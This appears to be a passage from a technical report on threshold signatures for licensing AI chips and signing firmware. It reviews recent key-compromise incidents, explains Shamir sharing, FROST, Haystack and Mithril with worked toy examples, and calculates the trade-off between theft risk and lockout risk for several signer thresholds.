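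Owners may not fully apply a fix even when one exists. In early 2026, attackers installed malware called BlackX on the computers of diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. BlackX exploited a Windows start-up flaw that BlackLotus had also used and that Microsoft had long since patched. The patch did not stop the old, signed program from running unless administrators also banned it manually, and many had not, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). The program's certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but that did not stop it from running either.

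The list of banned software has also had gaps. In July 2026 ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 vulnerable start-up programs with valid Microsoft signatures. SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) reports that nobody had explicitly revoked them. Matrosov and Pagani also found that the ban list on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for PC firmware, lacked entries that Microsoft's version included, which left some devices open to a known attack for more than six months. Banning these programs depended on the same kind of update as banning a stolen key, although no thief had signed any of them.

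Browsers can block compromised certificates much faster. On 17 October 2026 a researcher proved that he could sign with eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues certificates for websites. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Much other software still needed an update. Browsers can receive new ban lists over the internet without any action by their users, but an AI chip owner who wants to avoid a licence check would have reason to block such updates.

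Some keys, by contrast, cannot be changed at all. Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that protect cryptocurrency keys. In October 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had copied the key its wallets use to prove they are genuine, which is stored in write-once memory. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that the company will destroy its unsold stock and put a new key in future devices, while those already sold keep the old one. A chip maker that wired a licence key into its silicon, as in Petrie's 2025 design, would face a similar decision about its unsold chips if the key leaked, at a far higher cost per unit.

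### Whether a 2 of 3 rule would have helped

Whether threshold signing would have protected NVIDIA depends on where the key shares were kept. If NVIDIA had held one share and two outside organisations the others, Lapsus$ could have taken only one share from NVIDIA's network and could not have signed a driver with it. If the three shares had been on three NVIDIA servers, Lapsus$ might have stolen them all. More simply, NVIDIA could have destroyed both private keys once their certificates expired, because Windows needs only the public key to check old drivers.

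MSI had more to gain from threshold signing, because it could not easily replace its root keys. With a threshold signature, the signers could have refreshed their shares after the break-in, and the 116 devices would have needed no change. But MSI would have needed an outside signer whenever it released firmware for any of those devices.

The extra signers would have to keep their keys separate in practice, though. Binarly found private keys among MSI's source code, and a company that stores keys that way could easily store several shares together. Clevo's update package contained the private keys for both steps of the Boot Guard chain. Even if Boot Guard had required two independent signatures, anyone who downloaded that package could have made both.

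Separating keys after they are generated may also be too late to protect them. eMudhra generated 16 keys on HSMs in a single session on 30 April 2025. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that the company's own script then mishandled all 16 during a practice transfer. One faulty line cut eight keys to a single byte each, leaving at most 255 possible values. The other eight kept their full length but passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, and eMudhra eventually revoked those as well.

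If regulators A, B and C had each received one of the eight shortened keys, an attacker could have worked out all three from public information and met any threshold, however carefully the regulators guarded their HSMs. The weak keys produced valid signatures and went unnoticed through two audits. If each regulator had generated its own key with different software, the same mistake would probably have exposed only one key.

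A 2 of 3 rule would have done little to prevent PKfail. Engineers use test keys to try things out without waiting for anyone, so a test version of a 2 of 3 system would probably come with all three private keys in one folder. A manufacturer that forgot to replace one test key could just as easily forget to replace three. Keystone's case was different because every wallet needs the complete key to pass the check, and there was no signing process to divide among several signers.

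A second person could have caught PKfail by looking at the list of trusted keys in the finished firmware, which contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". A co-signer who required that inspection before signing would have helped, but so would an automatic check at a company with only one signing key. AI chip makers could make the same mistake in firmware that checks licences. Their engineers will need test licences during development, and if the test public keys remain in the released firmware, anyone with the test private keys can issue licences without the regulators. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the maker alone signs that firmware, so the regulators would have to ask to inspect it.

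## How several signers produce one signature, and whether a chip can check it

With a threshold signature, the chip still checks one signature against one public key. The extra work falls on the signers, who must split a private key and then use the pieces without putting them back together. Adi Shamir published the splitting method in 1979, and it needs only school algebra.

### Splitting a key with a straight line

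Suppose the private key is 7. Private numbers in this example are modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. For a 2 of 3 rule, a dealer draws a line whose height is 7 at z = 0 and picks the slope at random. With a slope of 3, the line is f(z) = 7 + 3z. Regulators A, B and C receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

- A gets f(1) = 10
- B gets f(2) = 13 = 2
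- C gets f(3) = 16 = 5

Two points fix a line, so any two regulators can work out its height at zero. They multiply each share by a weight that depends only on which two of them take part. For A and B the weights are 2 and 10:

2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 = 7 (mod 11)

A and C would use the weights 7 and 5. One share alone reveals nothing about the key. A knows that the line has height 10 at z = 1, but each of the 11 possible keys gives exactly one line through that point. For a 3 of n rule, the dealer draws a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

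If A and B actually did this sum, whoever did it would have the whole key. They need to sign without doing it.

### Signing with the shares

Several signers can jointly produce one Schnorr signature because signing only involves adding private numbers together or multiplying them by public ones. EdDSA, which NIST has standardised, belongs to the Schnorr family.

The public numbers in the example are powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps. The public key is 2⁷ = 128 = 13 (mod 23). A and B sign a licence like this:

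1. Each picks a secret one-time value, 4 for A and 9 for B, and publishes 2 raised to that power. A publishes 2⁴ = 16 and B publishes 2⁹ = 512 = 6 (mod 23). Multiplied together, these give 96 = 4 (mod 23).
2. Both hash this 4 with the public key and the licence. The result is a number called the challenge, here 5.
3. Each adds its one-time value to challenge × weight × share. A gets 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104 = 5 (mod 11), and B gets 9 + 5 × 10 × 2 = 109 = 10 (mod 11).
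4. Anyone can add the two parts: 5 + 10 = 15 = 4 (mod 11).

The signature consists of the 4 from the first step and the 4 from the last, which are equal only by coincidence. The chip works out the challenge for itself and compares two numbers:

2⁴ = 16 (mod 23)

4 × 13⁵ = 4 × 4 = 16 (mod 23)

They match, so the chip accepts the licence. A lone signer with the private key 7 and the one-time value 2 would have calculated 2 + 5 × 7 = 37 = 4 (mod 11) and produced the same signature, so the chip can't tell how many signers were involved.

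The one-time values keep the shares secret. Anyone who learned that A's one-time value was 4 could subtract it from A's part, leaving 1 = 10 × share (mod 11), and find that the share is 10. Using the same value for two different licences is just as dangerous, because subtracting one part from the other cancels the value and can reveal the share.

With numbers this small, an attacker can find the private key by trying 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on, reaching 13 on the seventh attempt. Ed25519, a common form of EdDSA, has about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible private keys, and the best known attack with ordinary computers takes around 10³⁸ steps.

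The four steps above also have a weakness that larger numbers don't fix. If a dishonest B opens many signing sessions with A at once and waits for A's published values before choosing its own, B can make A's answers combine into a signature on a licence A never saw. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg's FROST protocol prevents this. Each signer prepares two one-time values, multiplies the second by a hash of the message, the list of signers and everything they have published, and adds the result to the first. For example, A's 4 could come from the values 1 and 7 and a hash of 2, since 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 = 4 (mod 11). If B changes any input to the hash, A's contribution changes too, so B can no longer combine answers from different sessions into a signature.

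FROST takes two rounds of messages, and the signers can complete the first before they know what they will sign. The signers can check each other's parts. A's share has a public counterpart, 2¹⁰ = 12 (mod 23), which anyone can use to confirm that A's 5 is correct without learning the share. A team working on a variant called FaFROST argues in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the programme of a July workshop, that one saboteur could otherwise stall signing indefinitely. FaFROST keeps the two rounds and the ability to identify a saboteur, and adds a security proof that covers attackers who decide during signing which signers to corrupt.

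Many devices check ECDSA signatures instead. ECDSA multiplies the private key by another secret number, so the signers must multiply two numbers that none of them knows. Protocols that do this are more complicated, and mistakes in implementing them have exposed keys in deployed wallet software. At the same workshop, the custody company Dfns presented a version that prepares signatures in large batches at an average of 1.3 milliseconds each. That is about 770 a second, so Petrie's 23,000 licences a second would need about 30 such systems.

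### Creating the shares without a dealer

The dealer who drew the line knows the key is 7. To avoid this, each regulator can draw a line of its own and privately send the others their heights on it. Each regulator's share is the sum of the heights it holds:

| Regulator | Its secret line | Height for A | Height for B | Height for C | Published value (mod 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + z | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2² = 4 |
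| B | 1 + 5z | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2¹ = 2 |
| C | 4 + 8z | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Combined | 7 + 3z | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 × 2 × 16 = 13 |

The shares and the public key are the same as before, but nobody has ever added 2, 1 and 4. A thief would have to compromise two regulators even during setup.

A dishonest C could still send A and B heights from two different lines, leaving them with shares that don't work together. To prevent this, each regulator also publishes 2 raised to the power of its slope, which for C is 2⁸ = 3 (mod 23). B, which received the height 9 from C, can check that 2⁹ and 16 × 3² both equal 6 (mod 23). Each regulator must also prove that it knows the secret number behind its published value. Otherwise, the last one to publish could choose a value that cancels out the others and gives it sole control of the key.

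### Refreshing the shares

To refresh the shares, the regulators add a line that equals zero at z = 0, such as 4z, and each regulator contributes a secret part of that line. A's share changes from 10 to 3, B's from 2 to 10 and C's from 5 to 6. These are points on the line 7 + 7z, so the private key is still 7 and the public key is still 13.

Suppose a thief copied A's share before the refresh and B's afterwards. Combining them gives 2 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 120 = 10 (mod 11), which is the wrong key. But if the thief also finds a backup of B's old share, the thief can recover the correct key, 7. The encrypted backups that Petrie recommends would therefore need replacing at every refresh.

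A related procedure transfers the key to a different group, for example from 2 of 3 regulators to 3 of 5, again without changing the public key. The old shares can still be combined to sign, though, and nobody can prove that a former member has deleted its share. Two former members that kept their shares could forge licences for as long as chips trusted the public key.

### NIST's threshold call

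In January 2026 NIST invited researchers to submit threshold versions of its standard algorithms and of some newer ones. A full submission needs a specification, open-source code, measurements and a statement about patents. For the standard signature algorithms, the existing verification procedure must accept the signatures that the threshold version produces. Brandão and Peralta also require a proof of security against signers who actively cheat, and a discussion of how a group can recover after an attacker captures some shares.

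NIST is using the call to gather reference material from which it may later write recommendations. The call does not create a standard. NIST asked teams to present a preview first, and NIST (2026) lists 60 previews from three rounds: 26 in January, 10 in July and 24 in the autumn. By November it had not confirmed a deadline for full submissions.

For chips, the most important previews are those of schemes that split quantum-resistant keys. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr or ECDSA private key from the public key, and a chip with that public key in its ROM would then accept forged signatures for the rest of its life.

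### Haystack: splitting a hash-based firmware key

The NSA recommends two quantum-resistant schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware on national security systems. Both use only hash functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

Hash-based signatures are built from keys that can each sign one message. To make part of a one-time key, the signer hashes a secret value 15 times in a row and uses the last result for the public key. To sign the digit 5, the signer reveals the value after five hashes. The verifier hashes it ten more times and checks that the result matches the one used for the public key. Anyone could hash the revealed value once more and claim a signature on 6, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls when the message digits rise. A forger would have to reverse the hash to sign the lower checksum.

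If the signer uses the same one-time key for two messages, a forger can take the earlier of the two revealed values in each hash chain and may be able to forge a signature on a third message. LMS and XMSS therefore put many one-time keys (for example, 32,768) under one Merkle tree, and the signer records which ones it has used. A failed disk write, a cloned virtual machine or a restored backup can leave that record out of date, and the signer may then reuse a key.

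*Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) proposes a way to divide such a key among several trustees. Hashing shares of a number separately and adding the results doesn't give the hash of the number, so Haystack does all the hashing in advance. A trusted dealer fills a table with every value that a one-time key could reveal, and signing then only requires looking up one entry for each digit.

The dealer splits each entry using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. If an entry is 1011, A's share might be 0110 and B's 1100, both generated from short secret keys that A and B store. The dealer puts a correction, 0001, into a reference file. Combining all three with XOR gives 1011, and nobody learns the entry until A and B have both released their shares.

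This file holds a correction for every entry in every table, so it is large, typically 0.1 to 10 GiB. A common version of LMS has 67 chains of 16 values. At 32 bytes per value, the file takes up about 34 kB per one-time key, or 1.1 GB for 32,768 keys. Only the computer that coordinates the signing needs the file, and the trustees can be as simple as smartcards. A corrupted file or a dishonest coordinator can block signatures but can't forge them, according to Kelsey, Lang and Lucks (2025). The chip receives an ordinary LMS or XMSS signature.

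Under a 2 of 3 rule, the dealer reserves a third of the one-time keys for A and B, a third for A and C, and a third for B and C. If all three trustees shared every key, a corrupt C could use the same one-time key to sign one message with A and another with B, and then forge a signature on a third message. With separate sets, a pair would reuse a key by accident only if both members lost track of which keys they had used. Kelsey and colleagues argue that this makes the split version safer than the ordinary one.

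The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of trustees, which limits how many can take part. Under a two-thirds rule, nine regulators can form 84 different groups of six. If the tree contains about a million one-time keys, each group can sign about 12,500 times, which is plenty for firmware. Twelve regulators can form 495 groups of eight. Kelsey and colleagues consider more than about ten trustees impractical.

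The dealer can also give signers unequal roles. For firmware, it could require the chip maker and any one of three outside inspectors to sign, and reserve a few one-time keys for the three inspectors to use together in an emergency.

Haystack would be a poor fit for signing individual licences, because at 23,000 licences a second, a million one-time keys would last 46 seconds. With one signature for each large site, about 100 a day, the keys would last almost 29 years. But if signer B dropped out permanently under a 2 of 3 rule, only the third of the keys reserved for A and C would remain usable.

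A more serious drawback is the need for a trusted dealer, which is hard to avoid. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026) show that without a dealer or advance preparation, signers who want protection against a dishonest majority have to compute the hash function jointly, which takes a lot of computation. They see this as a strong argument against using SLH-DSA, NIST's other hash-based standard, where threshold signing may be needed. Haystack isn't practical for SLH-DSA either.

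PRAWNS, a hash-based proposal that Porechna discusses, leaves joint key generation unsolved and needs higher thresholds. To tolerate f corrupt signers out of n, the threshold t must be greater than (n + f)/2. With three regulators, one of them corrupt, all three would have to sign.

### Mithril: splitting an ML-DSA key

ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, is closer to Schnorr. The signer adds a random one-time value to the product of the challenge and the private key, but all these numbers must stay small. If the result falls outside a certain range, it could reveal something about the key, so the signer discards it and starts again. This is harder for a group, because the signers must decide whether to discard a result that none of them may see.

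*Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026) has each signer test its own part of the signature and reveal it only if it is safe. An attempt succeeds only if every part passes, so adding signers makes success less likely. Mithril compensates by making several attempts in parallel.

The shares also have to be small, and the weights in Shamir's method would make them too large. Mithril instead writes the private key as a sum of small secrets and gives copies of each secret to several signers. Under a 2 of 3 rule there are three secrets: one held by regulators A and B, one by A and C, and one by B and C. Each regulator is missing one secret, but any two hold all three between them. A 4 of 6 rule needs 20 secrets, and a 6 of 9 rule would need 126.

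Celi, del Pino and colleagues, in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, give the amount of data each signer exchanges per attempt at ML-DSA's lowest security level:

| Rule | Data per signer |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 15.8 kB |
| 3 of 5 | 73.5 kB |
| 4 of 6 | 388.4 kB |
| 5 of 6 | 524.8 kB |
| 7 signers, worst threshold | about 6 MB |
| 8 signers, worst threshold | about 70 MB |

About half the attempts succeed, so a finished signature needs twice as much data as a single attempt on average. A 4 of 6 attempt with signers in Taipei, Virginia and London took 751 milliseconds, which suggests about a second and a half per signature. That hardly matters for firmware releases. But at 23,000 licences a second, each regulator would handle around 18 GB of data every second under a 4 of 6 rule, or 0.7 GB under a 2 of 3 rule.

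Celi and colleagues tested Mithril with up to six signers and consider eight feasible. Nine regulators with a two-thirds rule would exceed that limit but remain within Haystack's range.

Mithril's main advantage over Haystack is that the signers can generate the key jointly. They can also split an existing ML-DSA key while keeping its public key, which would help a maker that had already shipped chips. Splitting an existing key reduces its security by 7 to 12 bits, which makes an attack 128 to about 4,000 times easier, though it would still take an enormous amount of work. However, a thief who had copied the complete key before the split could still use it.

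Mithril cannot identify a signer who sabotages an attempt. Since half of all attempts fail by chance, one regulator could block a few without arousing suspicion. Ten chance failures in a row would happen only about one time in a thousand, and the others could then try different combinations of signers until one worked. With 2 of 2 or 3 of 3, there would be no other combination to try. PQShield, which employs several team members, has two patents pending on the methods.

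*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, removes the limit on the number of signers by assuming that most of them are honest. To withstand three dishonest signers, Quorus needs seven to take part, whereas Mithril needs four. Quorus also takes at least 23 rounds of messages per signature, while Mithril takes six on average.

One version of TALUS, another ML-DSA proposal, is faster still, producing a 3 of 5 signature in 1.52 milliseconds, but it keeps the signers' joint one-time value inside trusted hardware. As in the Schnorr example, anyone who knows this value could in principle work out the private key from a finished signature, so compromising one component is again enough to defeat the scheme. A second version spreads the value among the signers and takes 4.09 milliseconds, and it assumes that a majority of them are honest. The TALUS team revised its slides in September after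 other researchers found a way to recover the key from an earlier version.

A government signer might face a further obstacle, because US federal bodies that issue certificates must follow the standard's own signing procedure, and most threshold versions change it. The ordinary verifier still accepts their signatures, but Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues argue in *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust* that such versions would need a new security review. In their system, SHIELD, the servers carry out every step of the standard jointly, and four servers can sign in under half a second. But all the servers must take part, and a trusted authority generates the key.

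### The autumn 2026 previews

The third round of talks ran from 30 September to 13 October. Of its 24 proposals, 15 concern signing, and seven of those target algorithms that NIST has standardised or is about to standardise. None of the seven covers ML-DSA. Most cover ECDSA or the Schnorr family. These algorithms suit chips already in use but offer no protection against quantum computers.

Two of the seven, TALH and ATMACA, are quantum-resistant. TALH, which has a single author, and Haystack are the only hash-based signing proposals in any of the three rounds that are meant to work with a NIST algorithm. ATMACA splits keys for FALCON, which has the smallest keys and signatures of NIST's quantum-resistant choices. *Thresholdizing Standardized FALCON Signatures* (Garg, Escudero and colleagues, 2026) had already presented the first threshold protocol whose output passes FALCON's ordinary verifier.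 Small signatures would be useful in Petrie's 2025 design, where every chip receives thousands of licences a day.

The TORTL proposal covers only joint key generation, for elliptic-curve keys (used by ECDSA and EdDSA) and the lattice keys of ML-DSA. A group could use something like it to remove the dealer from a scheme that otherwise needs one.

### What an unchanged chip can verify

Porechna sorts all these arrangements with two further tests besides resistance to a single compromised component. The first is whether the verifier receives one ordinary signature that it can check without any modification. The second is whether the signers can change the signature algorithm and keep their threshold system, including its protocol, its rules and any secrets they share. Applied to chips, the classification looks like this:

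| Arrangement | Works with a chip that checks one signature | One compromised component can sign | What the signers replace when the algorithm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built threshold signature, such as FROST or Mithril | Yes | No, if they generated the key jointly | The signing protocol, every share and the refresh procedure |
| General-purpose joint computation of the standard algorithm | Yes | No, if they generated the key jointly | The program they run together and every share |
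| Haystack | Yes | Yes, the dealer at setup | The protocol, every share and the reference file |
| Multisignature | No | No | Each signer's own key pair |
| Quorum-gated HSM | Yes | Yes, the HSM | The key and signing software in the HSM, but not the approval rule |

None of the designs in the survey passes all three tests, though Porechna does not claim that doing so is impossible. If the chip accepts only one ordinary signature and no single component may hold the key, the signers have to compute that type of signature together, so their shares and protocol are specific to it.

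If a chip's boot ROM can check only one signature on firmware, the chip can never support multisignatures, and the maker can choose between a threshold signature and an HSM. Petrie's 2024 design is more flexible for licences, because a firmware update could add code that counts several signatures. The 2025 design wires the licence check into silicon, so the maker has to decide before production whether the chip will support multisignatures.

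Changing the algorithm requires new verification code and a new public key on the chip, whichever signing arrangement is used. The work for the signers varies much more. Regulators who move from threshold ECDSA to threshold ML-DSA need a new key ceremony and different software, and may have to reduce the number of signers to six or eight. The program that requests signatures might not need to change, since it still sends a message and gets back a signature.

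With a multisignature, the regulators can switch to quantum-resistant signatures one at a time, but the group remains vulnerable until enough of them have switched. Suppose C has moved to ML-DSA while A and B still use ECDSA. An attacker with a quantum computer can forge the signatures of A and B, and the chip will count two valid approvals. To prevent this, the chip would have to require at least one quantum-resistant signature, which makes C's approval compulsory until A or B has switched too.

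## How much a threshold lowers the risk: a worked calculation

Nobody has run a licensing scheme for AI chips, so there is no record of how often thieves steal a regulator's key. To keep the arithmetic easy, this calculation assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen each year. The comparisons between rules are more informative than the percentages.

Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so stealing A's key makes it no easier to steal B's. Under a 2 of 3 rule, a forger needs exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

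3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

For any t of n rule, if p is the chance that thieves steal a given key, the chance that they steal enough is:

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from t to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of n. The same sum applies to the shares of a threshold signature. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proves that an attacker's chance of success cannot exceed this sum if compromises are independent and honest signers never approve anything false. The proof does not cover signers who rely on the same source or signers whom an attacker has deceived.

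| Rule | Chance of forgery in a year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 1 in 4 |
| One key | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 1 in 140 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.0086% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 1 in 870,000 |

The last three rules all require two-thirds of the signers, yet the risk under 4 of 6 is 84 times lower than under 2 of 3, because four thefts have to succeed instead of two. Extra signers can also raise the risk, as they do under the first rule. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of five regulators, a thief has five chances to find a careless one. A lone regulator that kept five complete copies of its key in five equally vulnerable places would face the same 22.6% risk.

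A threshold scheme can also be less secure than a single, better-protected key. If one well-guarded key has a 1% chance of theft and three new licensing offices have a 10% chance each, a 2 of 3 rule has a 2.8% chance of failing, almost three times that of the single key. With six such offices and a 4 of 6 rule, the chance would be only 0.13%. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) warns that splitting a key gives attackers more places to attack, so a low threshold may be weaker than an ordinary key.

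### Adding a weakness that all the signers share

Now add a 1% chance each year of a common-cause compromise that exposes every key at once, such as a flaw in an HSM model that all the regulators bought. If c is the chance of the shared event and P is the result from the formula above, the total risk is c + (1 − c) × P. For 4 of 6:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000086 = 0.0101, or 1.01%

| Rule | Independent thefts only | With a 1% shared weakness |
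|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 1.72% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.0086% | 1.01% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

Moving from 4 of 6 to 6 of 9 now barely lowers the risk. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) derives the same limit for systems that protect one encryption key with two different technologies. If the first layer has a chance a of failing by itself, and a shared event that defeats both layers has a chance c, adding the second layer can cut the risk by a factor of at most 1 + a/c. The same reasoning applies to any number of signers, since the shared event defeats them all. Here the factor is 1 + 5/1, so a threshold can make forgery at most six times less likely than it is with one key. If the shared event were as likely as an ordinary theft, a threshold could at best halve the risk.

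Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that designers should remove the largest shared cause first. Suppose the 1% risk from shared causes consists of 0.7% from using the same HSM model, 0.2% from a shared build server and 0.1% from a contractor who works for every regulator. Replacing the server and the contractor would still leave a risk of 0.7%. Buying HSMs from different makers instead would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.3%.

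The 1% is even more of a guess than the 5%. Safety engineers often describe shared failures with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that bring down the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), typical values are about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and the paper uses 20% for a "poorly separated" system. The example above has a beta factor of about 17%. If the total risk per key were 5%, the 4-of-6 failure rate would be 0.51% with a beta factor of 10% and 0.06% with a beta factor of 1%.

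Those typical values may be too optimistic for signing keys. Equipment breaks by accident, but a thief who faces six regulators will look for a flaw they share. In both the Ronin and Bybit cryptocurrency thefts, attackers defeated several signers through a single weakness. Even for equipment, engineers usually know a component's total failure rate well but have very little information about common causes, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013).

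### Lockout

The same formula gives the risk of lockout. Suppose each regulator is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. A 2 of 3 group cannot sign when two or more are away, which again happens 0.725% of the time, or about 64 hours a year. A 4 of 6 group cannot sign when three or more are away, which happens about 0.22% of the time, or 20 hours a year. Larger groups with the same two-thirds rule are better protected against both theft and lockout, as long as the failures are independent.

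Raising the threshold without adding signers is different. With nine regulators:

| Rule | Forgery in a year (independent thefts) | Share of the time in lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.0033% | 0.0033% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 0.064% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003% | 0.84% |
| 8 of 9 | Less than 0.0000001% | 7.1% |
| 9 of 9 | Less than 0.000000001% | 37% |

Raising the threshold from 6 of 9 to 8 of 9 increases the time in lockout from about six hours a year to 26 days. It also lowers the forgery risk, which was already 1 in 870,000. But once the 1% shared weakness is included, the forgery risk is 1% under either rule, so the higher threshold would give the regulators almost no extra security.

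The cryptologists who lost their election results needed all three trustees' keys to decrypt them. If each trustee had an independent 5% chance of losing their key, the chance of losing the results was 14.3%. Under the rule they chose for the rerun, which required any two of the three keys, it would be 0.725%.

Real regulators would not be equally reliable, and a rule that only counts signers ignores this. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, show how to choose a rule when each key has its own chances of loss, leak and theft. The rule can be any combination of keys, such as "A, plus either B or C". They found that adding a few easily lost credentials, such as passwords without a backup, to a cryptocurrency wallet could make it fail far less often if the rule accounted for their weakness.

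Suppose A's key has a 1% chance of being stolen, while B's and C's have a 10% chance each. An ordinary 2 of 3 rule has a 1.18% chance of failing, mostly because thieves could steal both B's and C's keys. Requiring A's signature and one other lowers this to 0.19%. But A can now stop all licensing alone, and if each regulator is unavailable 5% of the time, the group cannot issue licenses for 5.2% of the year instead of 0.725%.

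### Risk over several years

The forgery figures so far cover one year. If nobody notices a theft and the stolen keys stay valid, a thief can collect them slowly. After ten years, the chance that thieves have stolen a given key is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Putting 40% into the formula in place of 5% gives much worse results:

| Rule | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years, with shares refreshed annually |
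|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | Not applicable |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 13.0% | 35.4% | 7.0% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.0086% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 0.6% | 10.1% | 0.001% |

After ten years, a 2-of-3 threshold is hardly better than a single key. The last column assumes that the regulators refresh their shares every year and erase the old ones, so a thief has to steal enough shares within the same year.

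Refreshing helps much less against a shared weakness, which would give the thief all six current shares at once. If the chance of such a compromise is 1% each year, the ten-year risk for 4 of 6 is about 26% without refreshing and 9.6% with it. Nearly all of that 9.6% comes from the shared weakness.

### Likelihood and severity

A threshold changes how likely a forgery is, but not how much damage a successful forger can do. A thief needs at least t shares to forge even one licence. Whether the rule is 2 of 3 or 6 of 9, a thief who has t shares can sign anything the regulators could, for every chip that trusts their public key.

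If a million chips trust one key with a 5% chance of theft, a thief unlocks 50,000 chips on average. Under a 4 of 6 rule with independent thefts, the average falls to 86. Including the 1% chance of a shared weakness raises it to about 10,000. Each average combines a large chance of no harm with a small chance that all million chips accept forgeries.

Giving each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie suggests, limits the damage from a leak instead of making one less likely. With ten equal batches, the chance that at least one key leaks rises to 40%, but each leak exposes only a tenth of the chips, and the average number exposed is still 50,000. A regulator worried about a single disaster could combine separate keys with threshold signing.

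Lockouts differ in severity too. The cryptologists could vote again, and IACR (2025) scheduled the second vote to close on 20 December, 34 days after the first closed. Under Petrie's 2024 design, losing the licence keys could stop chips until new firmware was issued, and under the 2025 design it could stop them permanently.

### The best threshold for a Bitcoin wallet

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, try to calculate the best balance between theft and lockout. In their model, an owner with coins worth V loses everything if too few keys remain to sign. If the owner and a thief both have enough keys, each has an even chance of getting the coins. With u as the chance that the owner can sign and s as the chance that the thief can, the expected loss is:

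V × (1 − u) + V × u × s ÷ 2

The owner's chance of having enough keys, u, and the thief's, s, both fall as the required fraction of keys, τ = t/n, rises. Ray and Saraswathi assume that u = 1 − aτ²/2 and s = 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b set how quickly u and s fall. The best fraction is then √((b − a)/(ab)). In their example, with a = 1 and b = 2.5, it is 0.77, which is close to requiring 7 of 9 keys. At that fraction, the owner would have a 30% chance of lockout and the thief a 25% chance of having enough keys. Above 0.89, the formula for s gives a negative probability, so these curves are better treated as rough shapes than as estimates.

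According to the paper, owners who protect their keys better should choose a higher threshold, but this result seems to come from the curves it assumes. With nine independent signers, each unavailable 5% of the time, and equal losses from theft and lockout, the best rule is 5 of 9 if each key has a 5% chance of theft. If better protection cuts that chance to 1%, the best rule is 4 of 9, because theft is then a smaller risk than lockout.

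Ray and Saraswathi also find that the threshold should fall over time. They describe a company where two of three executives must sign to spend its coins. After a year any one of them can spend the coins, and after five years the chairman can spend them with a separate key. Bitcoin can enforce this schedule with time locks, which keep a spending rule inactive until a set date.

In the model, however, the threshold falls because the thief's chances decline with time. If they stay constant, so does the best threshold, even if the owner keeps losing keys. The paper also considers a thief whose access grows, and concludes that the threshold should still fall if the owner loses access faster than the thief gains it. But by its own formula, the later threshold is higher whenever the thief's access grows. For example, if a = 2, b = 4, the owner's access shrinks at a rate of 1 and the thief's grows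 at a rate of 0.5, then changing the threshold at time 1 should raise the fraction from 0.59 to 0.77.

For regulators, then, the case for a threshold that falls over time is weak. Stolen shares accumulate and the danger grows unless the shares are refreshed. Regular refreshing keeps the danger roughly level, which favours a constant threshold.

A threshold that falls during a lockout would also give attackers a reason to cause one. If regulators agreed that any one of them could sign alone after a month of lockout, a thief with A's key would only have to keep B and C offline for a month. Similarly, Alotaibi and colleagues prove that if one of their two-layer systems falls back on one layer whenever the other fails, an attacker who can block the second layer only has to break the first.

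Regulators, like Bitcoin owners, can weigh the expected loss from theft against the expected loss from lockout, but several of the model's assumptions don't fit them. The model treats 2 of 3 and 4 of 6 as the same rule because both require two-thirds, although their theft risks differ by a factor of 84 when thefts are independent. It also gives theft and lockout the same maximum loss, V. Regulators would have to estimate the two losses separately, because forged licences would benefit whoever had them, while a long lockout would stop every licensed chip, including those in hospitals. Finally, a Bitcoin owner always wants to be able to sign, but a regulator may refuse, perhaps for the same political reason as neighbouring regulators.

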